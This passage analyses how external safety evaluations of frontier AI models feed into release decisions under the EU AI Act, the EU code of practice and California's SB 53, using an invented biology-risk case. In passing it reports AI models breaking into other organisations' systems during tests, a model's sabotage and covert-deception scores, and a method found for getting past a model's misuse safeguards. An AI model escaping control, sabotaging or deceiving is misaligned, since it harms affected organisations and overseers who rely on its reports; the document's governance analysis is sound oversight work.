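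CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees more value in the tiers. It accepts that developers choose how much risk to tolerate, but argues that choosing in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance when a release is at stake. The chapter only partly prevents such adjustments. A signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but there is no such deadline for updates. A developer that received an unwelcome finding could raise the tier, release the model and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It would have to record how and why it made the change, which would be awkward if the reason was that an evaluator had found the model above the old tier.

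### How a finding enters the risk assessment

Under the code, systemic risk analysis includes external evaluations, the signatory's own tests and its research into how the harm might happen. The signatory uses this information to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then applies its risk tiers, adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. That decision must "take into account at least the information gathered" in the analysis, and this requirement gives external findings most of their formal weight before release.

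The code sets no minimum weight for an external result and does not rank it above an internal one. A developer that read its evaluator's results, found a flaw in the method and discounted them would probably keep the commitment, but one that never read them would break it.

The safety margin limits how far a developer can reasonably discount a result. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give two examples of uncertainty about tests: the tests may not draw out everything the model can do, and similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past. Disagreement between two tests is also evidence of uncertainty, so a developer should widen the margin after a contrary finding, even if it thinks the finding is mistaken.

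In the worked case, weighting the two trials equally gives an estimated benefit from the model of 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 25. The average is crude because the teams tested different versions of the model. Still, a developer that assumed no benefit would be relying entirely on its own inconclusive trial.

### Who decides that the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who determines this, but the rest of the chapter shows that signatories do. In Commitment 4, signatories commit to "determining whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Measure 1.1 refers to "the Signatories' determination", and the glossary defines acceptance criteria as those "that Signatories use to decide".

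It is hard to find more than one reasonable interpretation of the code on this point. Christoph Winter, the general editor of a legal commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, said in a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most consequential provisions on such models do allow more than one.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes independent external evaluators as playing "a key role" in the code's risk assessment. They supply key evidence, but only the signatory decides whether the risks are acceptable. If it finds that they are not, Measure 4.2 in effect bars release. The signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

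A signatory's framework must describe whether and how external actors, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, apart from the results of external evaluations. The signatory could use this description to commit to never releasing a model over the objection of a named public institute, but it would also comply if it stated that outsiders have no influence.

Companies also have some freedom to choose who weighs the evaluator's finding. Commitment 8 requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring that management and checking that the whole arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concludes that this allocation is the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying. Under the arrangement the code presumes adequate, the executives who manage the risk also run research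 or product development, while at least one executive without such duties monitors the process. An executive may therefore be weighing a finding that would delay their own product.

### What the developer must tell the AI Office

Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail in its Model Report why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.2(3), it must also describe how it decided to proceed, including "whether and how" input from the external evaluators informed that decision.

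The word "whether" seems to allow a signatory to answer that the input did not inform its decision. But Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to take the evaluation into account, and this answer would come close to admitting that it had not. It would be safer for the signatory to say that the evaluation informed the decision but did not change it.

The AI Office can consider evaluation results as well as the developer's reasoning. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and to explain how the evaluations were run and scored. It does not exclude external results. The report must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. In the worked case, the developer would have to report the evaluator's 40% as well as its own 20%.

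The signatory must also describe the access and other resources it gave the evaluators, or arrange for them to send this information directly to the AI Office. A developer that gave evaluators four days for a test would probably have to report that.

Under Measure 7.4, the signatory includes "any available reports" from its external evaluators in its Model Report. Inclusion does not imply endorsement, and the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. Some companies have offered the public less. In *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reported that OpenAI published agreed excerpts from evaluators' reports and had the final say over what went into its system cards, the public documents that accompany its models. Excerpts would not normally satisfy Measure 7.4 if a full report were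 available, although a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice* calls Model Reports "basically system cards".

Two qualifications weaken Measure 7.4. If the contract asks the evaluator only for a presentation, there may be no report to include, although the developer would still have to give the results. The duty also applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the developer may have written those obligations itself. An obligation that the evaluator owes only to the developer would be a poor reason to withhold a report from the regulator, because the developer can waive it and the regulator must keep the report confidential. But the measure does not distinguish these obligations from ones that protect someone else.

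### When the evaluator's report can arrive after release

Developers must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office does not approve the report, and the code gives it no set time to read the report before release, so a developer could send the whole report on the morning of the launch.

Measure 7.7 allows a signatory to delay most of its Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to cover only Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which are the signatory's reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique. The evaluation results under Measure 7.3 and the external reports under Measure 7.4 can come later with the full report.

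In the worked case, the developer could release its model and send the AI Office its explanation for rejecting the finding on the same day. The evaluator's own report could follow three weeks later, by which time the model might have millions of users.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What it would contain about an external evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within 5 business days of confirmation | The tiers against which the developer will judge the result |
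| Interim Model Report | Without delay, if the full report is late | Whether and how the evaluation informed the decision |
| Full Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Results, access given, reasons for choosing the evaluator and any available report |
| Updated Model Report | Within 5 business days of confirmation | New information since the last version |

External tests must normally be complete before release, but an evaluator may need another two months to write them up. The developer could then leave the external report out of its Model Report and still comply with the code, because none was available. It would have to add one only when an update was due. Signatories update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip this if the model has not changed. A late external report that did not undermine the developer's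 justification might therefore never reach the AI Office unless someone asked for it.

### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure does not mention external evaluators, so a developer could publish a summary saying it found the risk acceptable without revealing that an external evaluator disagreed.

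CSET criticises this limited disclosure because it leaves the public little to scrutinise. Another EU duty suggests that even a firmer obligation may not be enough. The AI Act requires providers to publish summaries of their training data, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that the published summaries were very difficult to locate.

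The evaluator could publish its own findings. Measure 7.4 is written as if the evaluator controls their publication, but the measure concerns what the developer includes in its report. Some contracts now require a pre-release evaluator to get the developer's approval before publishing. No clause in the code expressly prohibits this, and the code's definition of independence does not mention publication. A contract that let the developer block publication would be hard to reconcile with Measure 7.4, but the evaluator would have to make that argument against a company that might hire it again.

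### Findings made after release

Evaluators have clearer rights to publish once the model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, signatories give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought where available. The duty does not apply to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria, which makes it harder to exclude a critic without a stated reason.

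Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. An evaluator loses this protection if it deliberately disrupts the service, misuses personal data, endangers public safety or uses its findings as a threat. It must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings.

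A longer delay is possible if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. This could justify withholding the details of how a model helped someone grow a pathogen, but hardly the fact that 24 of 60 novices completed a harmless exercise.

Publication does not oblige the developer to do anything about the model. Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Such grounds include a serious incident, better test methods and new evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The signatory must also repeat the full risk assessment.

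The developer first decides whether a finding meets the "reasonable grounds" test. The AI Office can dispute that decision, because the test does not let a developer avoid an update simply by refusing to believe a well-run trial. But the code only requires the developer to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and it does not suspend sales in the meantime.

The AI Office has been adding detail to these duties. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, at the July 2026 meeting with signatories, the Office said data on how people use a model can feed into several steps of the risk assessment. The Office also said developers may rely on the risk already posed by competitors' models only in exceptional circumstances and under strict conditions. A developer that wanted to dismiss a finding because rival models were just as dangerous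 would therefore need strong evidence.

### Rejecting the finding in the worked case

The developer still wants to release its model and believes the evaluator is wrong. The following invented passage is the kind of explanation it could put in its Model Report:

> An independent external evaluator tested the model for biological risk before release. In its trial, 24 of 60 novices completed the proxy task with the model and 9 of 60 without it. The evaluator concluded that the model had reached our biology tier. We considered this result when we estimated the risk and again when we decided whether to proceed. We gave it less weight than our own trial because we believe the evaluator's participants were more experienced with chatbots than the novices in our risk scenario, and because the version it tested had fewer safeguards than the one we are releasing. As a safety margin, we assumed that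 the model raises the success rate by 19 points, the upper end of our own interval. In our judgment, a rise of that size on a proxy task does not amount to real help in making a weapon, so the release committee found the risk acceptable. We would revisit this conclusion if a trial with at least 300 people in each group found a rise of 15 points or more.

This would probably satisfy Measure 7.2(3), because it reports that the evaluator's input informed the decision, describes where the input entered and gives reasons for the outcome. A single sentence saying that the evaluation was considered "as part of a holistic assessment" would address "whether" the input informed the decision but not "how".

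The reasoning is weak. The code entitled the evaluator to a version with few safeguards, and the passage gives no data on the participants' experience with chatbots. The safety margin comes entirely from the developer's trial, although the evaluator's interval extends to 40 points. The developer also assumes a rise of 19 points while promising to reconsider at 15, which makes little sense unless it doubts its own assumption. Few outside groups could afford to recruit 600 people, so the review promised in the last sentence may never happen.

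The AI Office could raise all these points, and they might show that the developer had failed to justify its decision under Measure 7.2(1) or to apply an adequate margin under Measure 4.1. But the developer would not have to convince the evaluator or the AI Office before the release.

### Whether a duty to explain changes anything

Joel Christoph is fairly optimistic about documentation. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence in which evaluations produce claims about risk, documentation lets regulators in different countries check those claims, and incident reports show where they were wrong. On this view, the developer's explanation would matter most after something went wrong. If novices did use the model to make a weapon, investigators could see that the developer knew about the 25-point result and why it released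 the model anyway.

Maria Federica Martino Lena is more sceptical. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026), she argues that assessing safety involves choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. In her view, providers do not have to disclose these choices as decisions or answer for them.

The claim about disclosure seems too strong for signatories. They must justify their tiers and describe how they decided to proceed, and under Measure 10.1 they must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment so they can show them to the AI Office on request. But she is right that a developer can present a choice as if it were a technical result, as the invented passage does when it treats 19 points as too little to count as real help. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices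 visible. Like the code, it would require providers to explain their choices without requiring particular ones, so she seems to want better explanations more than a different kind of rule.

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. This leads to a deeper objection, that a good drafter can justify a wide range of releases if the law does not settle what risk is acceptable. The objection is weaker when the evidence is clear. If 55 of 60 novices had succeeded with the model, a developer would struggle to write a credible rejection. In close cases like the worked example, a competent compliance team could probably write one quickly.

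The duty makes it harder for a developer to ignore a finding quietly, because the Model Report should contain the evaluator's results as well as the developer's reasons. It restrains developers more if they expect a capable reader to challenge those reasons soon. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who led the chapter's drafting described the AI Office's staff as exceptional but few and constantly facing urgent deadlines, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The statement is reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

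## When the European Commission can overrule a provider

The developer in the worked case has released its model and told the AI Office why it rejected the evaluator's finding. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate such a decision, fine the developer, and require it to add safeguards or withdraw the model. These powers come from the AI Act, so they also cover companies that never signed the code.

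*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities share the enforcement of other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* pages contain the text of the main powers, and its *Article 101* page covers fines. The Commission generally needs more evidence to interfere more with a provider, although recall is an odd exception, at least as the Act is written.

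| Step | When it is available | Evidence required | Provider's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess compliance | None, but the information must be necessary | Written purpose and deadline |
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | When a majority of the panel votes for it | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level | No right to respond at this stage |
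| Commission evaluation (Article 92) | When information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | No stated minimum | Written reasons; objections to experts; court |
| Extra safeguards (Article 93) | After a Commission evaluation | "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | Procedural rights; court |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | No separate standard | Procedural rights; court |
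| Fine (Article 101) | After a breach or a refusal to cooperate | Intent or negligence | At least 21 days to respond; court |

### Asking the provider for information

The Commission can request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not need to suspect wrongdoing. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

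This power fills some of the gaps in the code. The Commission can ask for an evaluator's report even if the evaluator finished it after the release or a confidentiality clause kept it out of the Model Report. If the Commission does not know whether a report exists, it can ask the provider to list every external evaluation of the model. Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information and contains no exception for the provider's contracts with evaluators.

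The provider has no right to a hearing before the Commission sends a request. It may be able to challenge the request in court, since the Court of Justice can review all decisions the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page. But an informal request may not count as a decision. A provider that considered such a request excessive might have to refuse it and then contest the fine, which few companies would want to risk.

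### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission announced their appointment in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) and says most of them work in academia. Members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped draft the code's safety chapter, and Miles Brundage, who led the work on assurance levels. During their two-year term, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

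The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Suspicion is a low standard, but the vote may be harder. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members, 31 of the 60, and it could take some time for that many experts with other jobs to agree on one model.

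An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. A published external evaluation could therefore supply most of the evidence. Evaluators cannot issue alerts themselves, so if a developer rejected an evaluator's finding, the evaluator would have to convince the panel to issue one.

The Commission does not have to act on an alert and can act without one. An alert is still useful because the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a reasoned warning from experts it appointed. As of 5 November 2026, the Commission's page on the panel mentioned no alerts.

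### How the Commission tests a model itself

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information it requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert, and does not have to request information first. In both cases it must consult the member states' AI Board, which has no veto.

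The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page lists its entry into force as 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

The regulation gives the Commission far better access than hired evaluators usually get. The Commission can demand the model's source code, its weights (the parameters that training produces), and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. It sets the deadline and can specify the speed and capacity of the connection. SecureBio had no comparable rights when it tested Astra.

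The Commission has to demand access through a formal decision, so a provider should be able to challenge the demand in court. Under the EU treaties, a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, but the provider can ask the court to suspend it.

### Hired evaluators and appointed experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Their legal position differs from that of the evaluators a developer hires, though they may have the same skills.

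| | Evaluator hired by the developer | Expert appointed by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer | The Commission, through an open call, a standing list, public procurement or the scientific panel |
| Access to the model | What the developer grants, subject to the code if it has signed | What the Commission's decision demands |
| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, under the code | The Commission checks ownership, management, staff, resources and recent contracts |
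| Can the findings support a demand for extra safeguards? | Not by themselves | Yes |

When the Commission checks an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert, but the evaluator in the worked case would be a poor candidate because the developer recently hired it to test the same model. The check could also count against many other experienced evaluators, since the companies that need their services are mostly the ones the Commission regulates. The panel should therefore become more important, because its members cannot have such contracts during their term.

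The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection ends the appointment only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request extra safeguards only when its own evaluation, "carried out in accordance with Article 92", has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A hired evaluator's report can lead the panel to send an alert or the AI Office to start an evaluation, but it cannot replace that evaluation. The AI Office might not have to repeat all the work, though. Article 92 does not prescribe a method, so an appointed expert could perhaps reanalyse the evaluator's data and run only the tests needed to resolve the dispute.

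### From extra safeguards to recall

The Commission can request three kinds of measure under Article 93, where necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright;
- safeguards against a systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission can fine a provider that declines a request, even though the word "request" suggests that the provider may decline. The first kind of measure does not cover the duties in Article 55. If a provider's risk assessment is poor, the Commission therefore has to either show a serious concern about the model, justify a restriction, or fine the provider for the breach.

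To require safeguards, the Commission needs more than the panel's "reason to suspect", but presumably less than proof that the model will cause harm. The test is whether the model raises a serious concern of systemic risk in the EU, regardless of whether it crossed the developer's own threshold. A developer with a very lenient threshold could therefore have to add safeguards to a model that had not reached it. Conversely, a model above its developer's threshold may raise no serious concern if the safeguards work.

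The article sets no separate evidence standard for a recall. Read literally, it would let the Commission recall a model it had never evaluated, although the Commission must evaluate a model before it can request a better filter. A court would probably resist that reading, because a recall based on weaker evidence than the Act requires for a milder measure would be hard to justify as "necessary and appropriate". The literal reading makes more sense if the provider refuses access, since the Commission then cannot complete an evaluation.

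Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue. If the provider offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Article 93 does not provide for a hearing, but Article 94, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, covers providers' procedural rights. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives companies a right to be heard before an EU institution takes a decision against them. After the decision, the provider can go to court.

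### Whether the Commission can act before release

Under the Act, a developer decides whether to release a model and does not need the Commission's permission first, as it would under a licensing system. The Commission can later correct that decision if it has grounds. If it does nothing, the model stays on the market.

It is less clear whether the Commission can intervene before a release. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release. Articles 91 and 92 do not expressly exclude unreleased models, but they apply to "providers", a term tied to putting a model on the EU market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the Act's exemption for research puts testing out of the Commission's reach. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts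 questioning how far the powers extend.

The dispute became urgent after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission disagrees. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, in The New Indian Express, reports its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

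Even this position leaves out most testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market. On that view, the Commission could not use these powers on a dangerous model that stayed inside the developer's systems, and it could review the developer's decision to release the model only once the model reached the market.

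In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". That wording seems to cover a model that is about to go on sale, so this power may reach further than the Commission's other powers. To use it, the Commission needs prima facie evidence of a breach (evidence that points to a breach on first examination) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

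The second condition is the difficult one to meet. Having a dangerous model is not in itself a breach, and if a provider's duties begin only at release, it may have no duties to breach before then. The Commission would have a better case if, for example, the provider had refused to answer a request for information about a model already on the market.

A provider could also challenge the power itself. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and a ban on release seems to go further than that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's availability, and that it has only added a faster procedure. The provider might point out that Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. Both sides have a reasonable argument, so the EU courts may have to settle the question.

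Timing is also a practical obstacle, because signatories can submit the Model Report on the day of release and the AI Office may not know about a contrary finding until then. Someone would have to warn it earlier, perhaps through its whistleblower tool.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer in the worked case has a turnover of €2 billion, so its maximum fine is €60 million, or about 11 days of turnover. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

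Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. Releasing a model against an evaluator's advice is not itself a ground for a fine. If the release also breached the Act, however, the advice could help to show negligence, since a developer that knew about a 25-point result would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned.

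The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can also see the documents behind the findings, although sometimes only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to ten years in total. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

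A large developer might lose more by withdrawing its best model than by paying a €60 million fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow for as long as a company disobeys, but sets no rate for them. The ceiling on fines is therefore a weaker deterrent than it first appears, though a company with many European customers would have other reasons not to defy the Commission openly.

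### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, who represents providers and so was well placed to know, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday.

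According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not initially name the recipients of the safety questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

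The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider because a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered for some other AI products. For general-purpose models, Article 91 requires an answer, and Article 101 provides for a fine if the provider doesn't give one.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models escaped from tests. Constantin, relying on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about losses of control.

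On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests.

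Some news reports call this an investigation, but Virkkunen said in November that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. By that account, the Commission had used only the mildest of its powers three months after receiving them. That may be reasonable for a new regulator, and the Commission has at least asked the leading developers how they use outside evaluators.

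Virkkunen also told ECO that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. That duty comes from the code, not from Article 55, so she may have been speaking imprecisely. But if she was describing how the Commission now reads Article 55, a non-signatory such as Meta would find it much harder to argue that in-house testing is enough.

She has also gone further than the Act, saying in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act allows this if the company has reduced the risks enough.

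### Whether the AI Office has the staff and expertise

The AI Office had around 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express. Many of them work on other matters. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, well short of the 100 that the safety chapter's lead drafters had wanted.

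Benifei thinks the office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks it needs "far more people and technical expertise". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism that the Commission enforces the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says they have already made providers hand over information. That defends the law, but it does not show that the Commission can do technical work such as running a biology trial. The Commission's power to bring in outsiders is a better answer. It can use the panel, appoint other experts, and draw on the lead scientific adviser it has hired to support testing. These people could make up for missing expertise in biology or cybersecurity. They would be less help with the routine work of reading every Model Report and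 noticing which rejected findings deserve a closer look, and the AI Office cannot appoint an expert to examine a problem it has not noticed.

The Commission could also struggle to get access to a model. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had severely restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The agency was not using the Commission's evaluation powers, which might have helped. But fining a company is unlikely to secure access if another government forbids it to share the model.

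### How the worked case could end

The AI Office has the developer's explanation, with its odd safety margin and its unsupported complaint about the evaluator's participants. It could ask for both sets of trial data and the participants' records. If the records showed that most of the evaluator's participants used chatbots every day, while the developer's had barely tried one, the complaint would look much stronger, and the AI Office might reasonably decide not to intervene in the release.

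If the answers did not settle the question, the AI Office could appoint an expert to run a new trial on the version with the fewest safeguards. The expert would need about 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 15% to 30%. Those groups would be twice as large as in either earlier trial but still manageable. If the new trial found little or no benefit, the Commission would have no serious concern to act on.

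If the trial again found a rise of about 25 points, the Commission would still have to connect success in a harmless exercise with a large-scale risk in the EU. It could probably do so with evidence from biologists on how closely the exercise resembles the real task. The developer might then offer stronger filters or checks on who uses the model for biology, and the Commission could make that offer binding. This seems the most likely outcome once the evidence is strong, because the developer would keep its product on sale and the Commission would avoid a long court case.

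A developer that offered nothing could face a demand to add safeguards or withdraw the model. It could comply and sue, or refuse and risk a fine of up to €60 million. If it had published the model's weights, a recall would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

The Commission could also stop the model much earlier through interim measures, if it found the danger urgent and the developer's risk assessment poor enough to suggest a breach of Article 55. Otherwise the model would remain available during the requests, the trial and the negotiations, which could easily take many months. The AI Office might also never open the case, because the Act does not require the Commission to respond to an external finding or set a deadline for doing so.

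## What developers must disclose in California and New York

The developer in the worked case is also large enough to fall under California's law on frontier AI. The law requires the developer to publish an account of how it manages risk, and the state can seek a penalty if the account is misleading or if the developer breaks its own rules. The law does not require an external evaluation or empower any state body to order safeguards or withdraw a model.

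The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 followed the governor's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, and grew out of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, in which Bommasani and colleagues recommended "trust but verify". According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report advised lawmakers to prioritise public disclosure and also called third-party risk assessments essential. SB 53 turned the advice on disclosure into detailed duties, but it only requires developers to describe what they do about third-party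 assessment.

The disclosures concern "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biology, the model must have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon. Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. In the worked case, the gap between the proxy task and a real weapon would therefore help the developer under this definition too.

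### What the safety framework must describe

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code lists ten subjects, four of which bear directly on external assessment. The developer must describe how it approaches:

- defining its thresholds and assessing whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
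- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- "using third parties" to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards.

The verb "describes" does most of the work here. A developer that preferred to test its models in-house could publish this invented passage:

> We assess catastrophic risks with our own staff, who know our models best. We would consider using third parties if we lacked the expertise for a particular assessment, but so far we have not needed to.

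The passage is probably lawful, though unimpressive. The Attorney General could object that a company cannot describe how it approaches "using third parties" if it never uses any, and SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally in favour of its purposes. But the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill, so a court would probably hesitate to read a similar requirement into the word "using".

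The developer must review its framework once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could raise a threshold after an unwelcome finding and release the model before explaining the change, as under the EU code.

### What the transparency report must say about evaluators

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

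A developer can satisfy the clause on third-party evaluators by stating "No third-party evaluators were involved in assessing this model", if that is true and the developer did not promise otherwise in its framework. SB 53 does not define a third-party evaluator or require independence, so a developer could count consultants who earn most of their income from the company. The developer does not have to disclose what it paid them, how long they had for testing or which version of the model they tested.

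Developers can use a system card as their transparency report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February 2026 for a new coding model, contains far more about outsiders than the clause demands:

| Evaluator | What it tested | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking ability, on a near-final version | Average success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% on evading defences; no success on a harder set of multi-stage scenarios |
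| Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Deception and sabotage, on a near-final version | A sabotage score of 0.88 out of 1, against 0.75 for GPT-5.2; low but non-zero rates of covert deception |
| UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards against misuse for hacking | A general method of getting past them, found in about 10 hours; with up to 200 tries per request, it worked on 78% of a test set |
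| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Hacking ability | Useful progress after tens of hours of work, including new software flaws |

OpenAI released the model despite the British result. It judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, partly because it also monitors accounts and can ban users. OpenAI does not report whether any of the four evaluators agreed with that judgment, or whether they thought the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. SB 53 does not require this information, so even a fairly generous report that includes the evaluators' measurements can omit their conclusions about the release.

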